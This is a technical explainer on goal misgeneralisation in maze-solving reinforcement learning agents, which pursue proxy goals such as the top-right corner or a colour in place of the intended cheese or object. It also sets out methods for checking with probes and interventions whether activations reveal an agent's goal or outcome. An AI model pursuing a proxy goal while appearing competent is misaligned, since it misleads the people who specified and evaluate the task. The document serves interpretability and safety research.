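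Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes, then discarded those with the cheese inside the training region and those without a decision square because the cheese was on the way to the corner. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the mouse got the cheese 71.4% of the time. The mouse ignored the cheese in the earlier experiment, where the cheese had always been in the corner itself during training. Mini and colleagues also found that networks trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 area. The difference between the two results therefore fits the gradual effect of widening the region.

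Success over a whole episode depends on both the mouse's choice of goal and its ability to get there. The mouse samples each move from its policy's probabilities, so a longer route requires more correct moves in a row. If each move is correct with probability 0.95, the mouse completes a 5-step route without error 77% of the time and a 30-step route only 21% of the time. Because it can turn back after a mistake, its success rate would fall less steeply, but would still understate how attractive distant cheese is to the mouse. Grietzer and Turner avoided this problem in their experiments with hand-edited mazes by measuring the probability of a first move towards the cheese at the decision square. This probability also captures differences in degree that the success or failure of a single episode can't. It reliably fell when they lengthened the path to the cheese and kept the straight-line distances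 the same.

The mouse's choice depends on the layout in other ways too. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted from three distances whether the mouse would get the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

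The mouse was less likely to get the cheese as each distance grew. The regression was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances lowered it by less than one percentage point.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most surprising factor, because an agent that discounts delayed rewards should be affected only by the number of steps. It is also the least certain, because it has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, and leaving it out did not reduce accuracy when Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs. The regressions predicted success over the whole episode, so some of the apparent effect of distance could come from the extra chances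 to go wrong on a long route.

The mouse missed the cheese in 28.6% of runs, but it was not necessarily pursuing the top-right corner in all of them. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, at first treated runs that fitted neither target as exceptions, but later concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". The mouse's choice at a decision square shows which of two routes it prefers there, but checking where it was going requires the rest of the trajectory.

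### Colour against shape

The 89% preference for the yellow gem has a different weakness. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible in about half and the gem invisible in about 20%. When the objects remained visible, they were only one to four coloured pixels in size.

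To estimate the size of this bias, suppose a mouse has no preference between the two objects when it sees both or neither, and goes for the visible one when it sees only one. It would choose the gem in about 65% of runs (50% plus half of the 30-point difference in visibility). The observed rate is 89%, so poor visibility probably explains part of the preference but not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test to remove these problems. Every maze was 5 × 5 with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and made the episode end when the mouse reached either one. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

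In the main experiments, the researchers trained 100 agents at a time, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels the agent trains on. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. To check that an agent was still competent, they measured how many steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. When they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

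Most agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, in agreement with the 2022 result, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

The apparent preference for shape may come from which colour channel the agent happened to learn to use in training. The network receives each image as separate grids for red, green and blue, and yellow combines full red and full green. An agent can therefore learn to detect a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that uses only the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line. One that uses the green grid can see both, and the line also has the familiar shape.

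To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line (*R*² = 0.56). This supports the channel explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

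Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line against a black background to show no goal misgeneralisation, because the line is visible only in the red grid. But when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again divided roughly evenly between the two. The researchers had no explanation for this.

They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, then giving each agent 11 choices, each between two objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. A preference found in one trained network may therefore disappear when someone repeats the training with a different seed.

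### Preferences in 298 agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young ask how the whole course of training affects an agent's later choices. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, in one or two stages of 3 million steps. For example, an agent might learn to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible first goals, with one agent trained on each. They then continued training each of these agents with each of 8 second goals, which brought the total to 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, in at least some of the mazes.

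The tests paired objects from a larger set of four colours and six shapes, including green and two shapes that were never training goals. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran each of the 298 agents 100 times with every pair, over 8 million episodes in total. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If objects *A* and *B* have scores *V*, the predicted probability that the agent chooses *A* is

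$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Scores fitted on three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices are therefore mostly consistent with a single ranking. The calculation uses no information about the agent's training.

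Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the effect depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Goals learnt early also persisted. The agent that learnt to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. Across the two-stage agents without distractors, a feature that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than it did in otherwise identical training without that feature.

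When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the existing preference and limited how much a new one developed. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent preferred red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the stages therefore mattered in this case, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

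### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict these preferences with their method, latent policy gradients, which replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers called latent variables. The method simulates how training would change these numbers, then uses them to predict the agent's choices.

Each object has a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. For a red cross, the entries for "red" and "cross" are 1 and the rest are 0. If *w* is the list of latent variables, the value of an object is

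$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

The matrix *S* determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how strongly training on one feature affects another. When a maze contains one object, the predicted probability *p* that the agent goes to it is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. With two objects, the predicted probability of going to each is proportional to its $e^{v}$, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

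For each stage of training, the method adjusts *w* in small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

where *p* is now the probability of reaching the training goal, and *h*(*p*) is the entropy, which is largest when *p* is one half. The first term raises the value of the goal and the second stops *p* from getting too close to 1. They balance when the value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so the value settles at about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

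Without a distractor, the result of training on a goal *g* until the value settles has a simple form:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of its target. Geometrically, training moves the latent variables by the shortest route to the plane where the goal has its target value. The next stage starts there and moves them to the plane for the next goal.

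With Brown and Young's fitted matrix and latent variables that start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond 29%, so the simulated agent prefers the object with the goal's shape. Training on a red diamond gives a red cross and a blue diamond about 42% each. The balance between colour and shape therefore depends on the particular colour and shape.

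The same calculation reproduces the persistence of early goals. Suppose the first goal is a blue diamond and the second is a red cross. The two have little in common in the fitted matrix, so the blue diamond keeps about 91% of its target value after the second stage. If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the red cross already has 42% of its target value when the second stage begins. The second update is then only 58% as large as it would be from scratch, and a blue cross ends with about 20% of the target value instead of 63%. Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal learns less about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

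*S*, τ and the starting value of the latent variables contain 57 numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of all the agents together. They measured the error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies, which is zero when they match. They also compared the method with simpler alternatives.

| Prediction method | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
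|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages at once, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No influence of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier training matters, since the method that uses only the last stage has a high error. The order of the stages matters much less overall, since ignoring it raises the error only from 0.151 to 0.153 when the methods are fitted to all agents. The right-hand column shows the most useful test, in which the method had to predict the results of two-stage training from one-stage training alone. It did better than every alternative, though its error was higher than when it was fitted to all agents.

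In 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, the fitted method also identified the object that the agent reached more often. This falls to 79.03% if runs in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. The lower figure is more comparable to the 89.73% for the Elo scores, which also compared one object directly with another. Training history therefore predicts an agent's preferences fairly well, but observing some of its choices predicts the others better.

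### Why colour prevailed in one test and shape in another

Brown and Young's results may differ from those from 2022 partly because the shapes of their objects were easier to see. They drew each object in a cell of 16 × 16 pixels, while objects in the original maze with a line covered only one to four pixels and had hardly any visible shape. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, where most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

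The result also depends on which features are tested. In Brown and Young's fitted matrix, the cross has a strength of 8.9, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. A test that used only diamonds could have suggested that colour was more important. Yellow occupies two colour channels, sharing one with red and one with green, whereas Brown and Young used red, green and blue objects that each occupied one channel. The 2022 agents also had 15 convolutional layers, while Brown and Young's had 3. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the results do not support a general rule that agents follow either colour or shape.

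Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Their averages over many agents are less affected by this than their individual results, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments show that the same training can produce competent agents with different preferences. Researchers who want to know whether a network's activations reveal its goal therefore need to test the behaviour of that same network, rather than another trained the same way.

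## How to measure whether representations separate success from failure

A behavioural test shows where an agent goes, but not what its network computes. To study that, experimenters record the network's activations during many trajectories, label each trajectory, and check whether the activations predict the labels of held-out trajectories. The calculations are fairly simple, but it is harder to make sure that a good prediction comes from the property of interest rather than something correlated with it.

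### Recording and labelling trajectories

Suppose the agent is the mouse in Maze, with the usual convolutional network. The experimenter runs it several times in each of many mazes, sampling its moves from the policy so that the same maze can produce both successes and failures. The experimenter then labels each trajectory 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese before time runs out, and 0 otherwise.

A trajectory of 100 steps yields 100 sets of activations in every layer, so the experimenter must choose a layer and a time step. The convolutional layers still have a grid that corresponds to the maze, while the final 256 numbers, which the actor and critic share, are closest to the action output. The time step matters at least as much as the layer. One step before a success, the mouse is next to the cheese and almost any layer would reveal it, whereas at the first step the activations can reflect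 only the maze.

The experimenter then splits the data into one part for fitting a classifier and another for testing it. All the data from a given maze should go into the same part. Consecutive steps in a maze look nearly identical, so if both parts contained steps from the same maze, the classifier could identify the maze and repeat its label from the fitting data.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. For every square of the board, they tried to predict from the agent's activations whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They fitted their classifiers on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

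### Fitting a linear probe

The usual classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the activations are 2 and 1, the weights 1.5 and −1, and the constant −1, the sum is 1 and the predicted probability of success is 0.73. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise

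$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y* is the label and *N* the number of examples. The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to what actually happened. The second discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

A linear probe mostly finds information that the agent's network has already put into a simple form, whereas a large neural network might predict the outcome better by solving the maze itself. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 weights (32 activations at one square times five possible answers). They also fitted probes directly to the board, without the agent's network. The probes on activations did far better, which suggests that the agent's network had computed something about the agent's future moves.

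A probe's good score on the data used to fit it means very little. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of an image classifier. Each probe was fitted to 50 images with the object and 50 without, and all 148 sorted their 100 images perfectly. On new images, their average accuracy was 81%. Perfect fits are expected when there are more activations than examples. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can almost always fit 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A useful check is therefore to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. The score on held-out data should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information about the test data has leaked into the fitting.

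### AUROC and the silhouette score

Accuracy can also mislead on held-back data. If the mouse succeeds in 90% of trajectories, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate. AUROC avoids this by comparing pairs. If *s*₊ is the probe's score for a random success and *s*₋ its score for a random failure,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Suppose a probe gives two successes scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that gives every trajectory the same score gets 0.5, regardless of how common successes are.

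The silhouette score measures separation without fitting anything. For each trajectory *i*, let *d*ₛ be the average distance from its activations to those of the other trajectories with the same label, and *d*ₒ the average distance to those with the opposite label. Then

$$S_i = \frac{d_o - d_s}{\max(d_o, d_s)}$$

The score for the whole data set is the average of these values. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means two tight groups far apart from each other and 0 means hardly any separation.

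The two measures can give very different results because the silhouette score weighs all differences between activations equally. Suppose 256 activations each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and success raises one of them by 6. Two trajectories with the same label are then about 22.6 apart, and two with opposite labels are about 23.4 apart. The silhouette score is only about 0.03, but a probe that reads the one informative activation has an AUROC above 0.9999. A low silhouette score therefore shows that outcome is not the main way in which the activations differ, though they may still separate success from failure.

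### Clusters and two-dimensional maps

Unlike a probe, clustering starts without labels. The experimenter groups the activations, then looks at what the members of each group have in common.

In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) tried this on Mountain Car, a task where a car must reach the top of a hill. The car can sometimes drive straight up, but otherwise it must first back up the opposite hill to gain energy. They ran a trained agent from 100 starting combinations of position and speed, and recorded 64 activations from its second-to-last layer at every step.

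They first compressed the 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a method that tries to keep nearby points close together and distant points apart. They chose 13 because 13 combinations of the activations accounted for about 99.9% of the variance. They then used TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory wherever its direction changes sharply and groups the pieces that lie close together and point the same way. A piece with enough neighbours within a set distance can form the core of a cluster. One trajectory can therefore pass through several clusters, each representing a stretch of similar behaviour.

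TRACLUS found 17 clusters in the original activations and 42 after the compression. It is hard to say which number is better because the procedure relied partly on judgement. For example, Remman and Lekkas chose PaCMAP's most influential setting by plotting the data in two dimensions and picking the value that separated it most clearly. The clusters still helped identify two situations in which the agent drove badly. In one of these, forcing the car to accelerate left for a single step got it to the goal five steps sooner. But all the trajectories in the study reached the goal, so the clusters show different ways of succeeding and cannot show whether the activations separate success from failure.

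Another popular method, t-SNE, draws activations as points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) used it on nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun. With an ordinary PPO agent, the points spread out without forming clear clusters. The researchers then trained an agent with an extra module, which learned to place the activations on a plane and sort them into eight clusters. t-SNE produced many small clusters for this second agent, but their arrangement changed drastically when the researchers halved the number of states or changed the random seed. The module's own map stayed the same, because it is a fixed function once training ends.

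A stable map is easier to check, but training the module also makes the agent's own activations cluster more tightly. Clear clusters in this agent are therefore not evidence that ordinary agents have them.

A stable cluster can also be misinterpreted. In Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, Zhang and colleagues described one cluster as moving to the right-hand edge and touching the mushroom. Fifteen evaluators each watched clips from the clusters in two games and generally agreed that the descriptions fitted. But in one episode, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in sight, and its activations stayed in that cluster. The researchers concluded that the cluster depended on the right-hand wall, which usually accompanies the mushroom, so anyone who had named the cluster "reaching the goal" would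 have mistaken a proxy for the goal.

### Why a clean picture is weak evidence

Two groups that are well separated in a t-SNE plot may be barely separated in the original activations. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1.

The reason is that t-SNE uses only relative closeness. It gives each pair of points *i* and *j* a similarity based on the distance *d* between them:

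$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where σ sets how far the neighbourhood of point *i* extends. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the similarities stay the same, and so does the plot.

For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 10 apart between them, the silhouette score is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes the distances about 100.0 within a group and 100.5 between groups, which lowers the score to about 0.005. Yet t-SNE produces exactly the same plots for both data sets. It can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of data with two real clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the plot.

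Measuring in the original activation space avoids these distortions, so a map is best used to get ideas for what to measure. Even if successes and failures form distinct groups in that space, something other than the outcome may explain the difference.

### When the probe recognises the layout

Because some mazes are harder than others, a probe can predict outcomes without detecting anything about a particular attempt. Suppose the mouse succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts at an easy layout and 5 of 50 at a hard one. A probe that detects only which layout the mouse is in gives every attempt at the easy layout a high score and every attempt at the hard one a low score.

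| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy layout | Hard layout | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | 1 |
| Easy layout | Easy layout | 45 × 5 = 225 | 0.5 |
| Hard layout | Hard layout | 5 × 45 = 225 | 0.5 |
| Hard layout | Easy layout | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 |

The total credit is 2,250 out of 2,500, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each layout, the probe gives successes and failures the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

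Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the relationship in general terms. If *q* is the fraction of success–failure pairs in which both attempts come from the same layout, then

$$A_{\mathrm{pooled}} = q\,A_{\mathrm{within}} + (1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{between}}$$

With two layouts, *q* is 450/2,500, or 0.18, and with many layouts it becomes very small. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found a *q* of about 0.0007 in a data set of 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each. Going from guessing to perfect prediction within every task would raise a probe's pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. The pooled AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well the probe ranks tasks by difficulty. In language models, this difficulty ranking can account for most of a seemingly strong result.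 One probe that Bulut tested scored 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems.

Keeping each layout in one part of the data does not solve this. The probe can still learn what hard mazes have in common, such as a long route to the cheese, and recognise a hard maze it has never seen. A better control, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues apply to tasks, is to calculate the AUROC separately for each layout *u*, then average the results, weighting each by its number of success–failure pairs:

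$$A_{\mathrm{within}} = \frac{\sum_u m_u A_u}{\sum_u m_u}$$

Here *m* is the number of pairs, which is the layout's successes multiplied by its failures. The experimenter can shuffle the labels within each layout to estimate how far this average would differ from 0.5 by chance. If each layout has only one attempt, the within-layout figure cannot be computed. The experimenter can instead compare the probe with a predictor that is given only facts about the layout, such as the length of the route.

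The within-layout test is limited for agents without memory, such as the usual convolutional mouse. Whenever such a mouse stands on the same square of the same maze and sees the same image, its activations are identical. If it then succeeds on one attempt and fails on another, the difference comes from the random sampling of its moves, and no probe on those activations could have predicted it. The activations can at most indicate how likely success is from there, which may still help find layouts in which the agent is likely to fail.

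### Length, elapsed time and the visible state

Once two attempts at a maze diverge, they can differ in many ways besides their activations, including length. A successful trajectory ends at the cheese, while a failed one usually lasts until time runs out, so any measure that adds up or averages over a whole trajectory may detect length instead of failure. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, encountered this problem when they studied how a language model's activations move from turn to turn in a conversation. Failed conversations were longer, and a longer path tends to be more curved and more spread out whether or not the conversation fails. They therefore recorded one set of activations per turn and compared successes and failures at the same turn.

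The simplest control is a classifier given only the length so far. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built such a baseline from three numbers. At all four points they tested, its pooled AUROC was higher than that of their best probe on 2,048 activations. Within tasks, the length baseline was no better than chance.

The choice of time step can also leak a trajectory's length. If an experimenter records every trajectory a quarter of the way through, the recorded step depends on when the trajectory ended. For example, if successes take 40 steps and failures 400, the successes are recorded at step 10 and the failures at step 100. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had about as much of the run as input. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

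Recording every trajectory at the same step number fixes this but introduces a smaller problem. At step 60, successes that took 40 steps are missing from the data, so a change in the score between steps 20 and 60 may reflect a change in the sample. Using only trajectories that last at least 60 steps keeps the sample constant. Another check is to fit a probe that separates early steps from late ones, using only successful trajectories. If that probe also separates successes from failures, elapsed time could explain the original result.

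Even at the same step, the image alone may be enough to predict the outcome, for example when the mouse is beside the cheese in one attempt and in a distant dead end in another. An observation-only baseline, fitted to the pixels instead of the activations, measures how much of the result the image explains. If an agent has no memory, its activations cannot contain information that is absent from the current image, so a better score for the activations means only that the network has made the information easier to read.

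*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates why this baseline matters even after a within-layout comparison. The study used a probe on a language model's activations to identify the correct answer in pairs of answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The probe was right in 71% of 237 pairs, while a simple classifier given only the words was right in 76%. Timing was also a clue, because the conclusion came later in the correct answer in 78% of the pairs.

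Experimenters can also remove many of these differences when they build the data set. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched each stretch of a successful robot trajectory with the most similar-looking stretch of a failed trajectory from the same task, near where the failure began. The equivalent in Maze would be to compare attempts with the same walls and the mouse on the same square.

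### When the probe reads the proxy

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect the wrong property. Suppose an experimenter wants a probe that shows which of two branches at a junction leads to the cheese. In 9,800 of 10,000 mazes, the cheese is in the top right corner. In the other 200, the cheese and the corner are down different branches. A probe that detects only which branch leads to the corner would still be 98% accurate.

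Holding back whole mazes for testing would not expose the error, because a random test set would also contain about 2% distinguishing mazes. Shuffling the labels would not expose it either, because the score would fall to chance, as it should. The experimenter has to report a separate score for the 200 distinguishing mazes, where this probe would be wrong every time.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far probes rely on such accompanying features. For example, they fitted a probe for horses, collected images without horses that it had misclassified as showing horses, and fitted a second probe using those images as the positive examples. Across 148 kinds of object, the second probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, even though they were never trained on images of the object they were supposed to detect. The two kinds of probe also had similar weights,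 with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

One way to reduce the problem is to whiten the activations before fitting the probe, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), this can make probes considerably less reliant on accompanying features, even when the experimenter does not know what those features are. It does not guarantee that the probe reads the intended property, so the probe still needs to be tested on distinguishing mazes.

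### Changing the activations

If a probe predicts correctly even on distinguishing mazes, the information is in the activations, but the agent may not use it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the most accurate probe can be the least relevant to behaviour. They fitted probes that predicted a person's year of birth from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. Then they took the part of the activations that a probe reads, copied it from one person's prompt to another's, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the first person's decade. If *v* is the direction that the probe reads, scaled to length 1, the change is

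$$\Delta a = \left(v \cdot a_{\mathrm{source}} - v \cdot a_{\mathrm{base}}\right) v$$

A probe fitted without a penalty on large weights had a lower prediction error (0.067) than one fitted with a suitable penalty (0.251). But copying along the unpenalised probe's direction left the error in the model's answers at 13.7, the same as doing nothing, while copying along the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1.

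The formula for the weights explains the difference. For a probe that predicts a number, the weight on each independent direction of variation is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and *n* the number of examples. Take one direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations barely vary. With λ/*n* at 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

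This result and the advice to whiten concern different aims, though they seem to conflict because whitening removes the differences in variance that the penalty relies on. Whitening improved accuracy when an accompanying feature became unreliable, while the penalty helped to find directions that affect the model's output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the penalty by its effect in interventions. Both aims matter when probing for an agent's goal, so it makes sense to test any probe on distinguishing levels and with interventions.

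The two main kinds of intervention are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes information by replacing an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average, or its value in a randomly chosen maze. Activation patching replaces it with its value from a specific other run. If ablation stops the mouse from going to the cheese, the activation was necessary for that behaviour. If the mouse was going to the corner and patching sends it to the cheese, the new value was sufficient to change its course.

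*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that ablation and insertion can give different results. For example, suppose two channels are each 1 when the cheese is close and 0 when it is far away, and the mouse goes for the cheese if their sum is above 0.5. When the cheese is close, ablating one channel lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the mouse still goes for it. When the cheese is far away, inserting a 1 into either channel raises the sum from 0 to 1, so the mouse now goes for it. Ablating one channel at a time would suggest that neither matters, although each can control the decision.

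The details of an intervention can change its result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure of success and the reference data as choices that researchers often leave unstated. It also cites evidence that an intervention can alter behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. One cause is that a replacement may create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Experimenters can check for this by measuring how far the altered activations are from the normal ones:

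$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags values of *D* above 2 by default. That threshold would be too low for large groups of activations, since an ordinary set of 64 has a distance of about 8. Experimenters should therefore compare *D* with its usual values in unaltered runs.

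*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence strong when replacing activations restores a behaviour, ablating them removes it, and both effects hold on new examples. Altering unrelated activations by the same amount should also have little effect.

### A combined test in Maze

Together, these methods can test both outcome separation and goal separation. A mouse that always heads for the corner would be a poor subject because it would provide no runs towards the cheese for comparison. The network Mini and colleagues studied, trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 region, is more suitable because it pursues both the cheese and the corner.

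1. Generate two sets of mazes. In the coinciding set, the cheese is in the top right corner. In the distinguishing set, it is outside the 5 × 5 region and off the route to the corner, so that there is a decision square. Use each arrangement of walls several times, with the cheese at different places down the same side branch, which leaves the decision square where it is. Keep all mazes with the same walls in the same part of the data.
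2. Run the mouse several times in each maze. Record activations at fixed early steps in both sets, and also when the mouse first arrives at the decision square in the distinguishing set.
3. Label the outcome (whether the mouse got the cheese in time) separately from the destination (whether it reached the cheese first, the corner first, or neither). An agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings, as Arghal and colleagues point out.
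4. Fit an outcome probe on the coinciding set, then test it on new mazes from both sets.
5. Fit a destination probe on part of the distinguishing set, and test it on mazes with new walls.
6. Ablate or replace the activations that the probes read, and see whether the mouse changes course.

In the coinciding set, getting the cheese, reaching the corner and reaching either one are the same event, so the outcome probe could learn to predict any of them. Testing the probe on the distinguishing set shows which one it learned. Suppose that in 1,000 runs from that set, the mouse reaches the corner first in 600, the cheese first in 300, and neither in 100. The table gives the AUROC of three ideal probes, each of which scores a run 1 if the event it predicts happens and 0 otherwise.

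| The probe predicts | AUROC for reaching the cheese first | AUROC for reaching the corner first | AUROC for reaching either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Reaching the corner | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reaching either | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A real probe's scores would be less clear-cut but still informative. If they resemble the first row, the probe has learned something that tracks the intended goal. If they resemble the second, it classifies misleading failures as successes. If they resemble the third, it separates competent runs from capability failures, whichever goal the mouse pursues. If all three scores are near 0.5, the probe probably relied on something specific to the coinciding mazes. The mouse rarely fails in familiar mazes, so this step needs many runs. At a failure rate of 2%, for instance, collecting 200 failures takes 10,000 runs.

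The actor computes its action scores directly from the final 256 activations, so a linear destination probe on them can easily read whether the mouse is about to go left or right. If the cheese were usually on the left, this would look like knowledge of the destination, so the cheese branch should lie in each direction equally often. The probe should also do better than a prediction from distances in the maze, such as the regression by Mini and colleagues. Otherwise, the activations may encode only how far away things are. Doing better on new walls is evidence of goal separation, but does not yet show that the mouse's choice depends on it.

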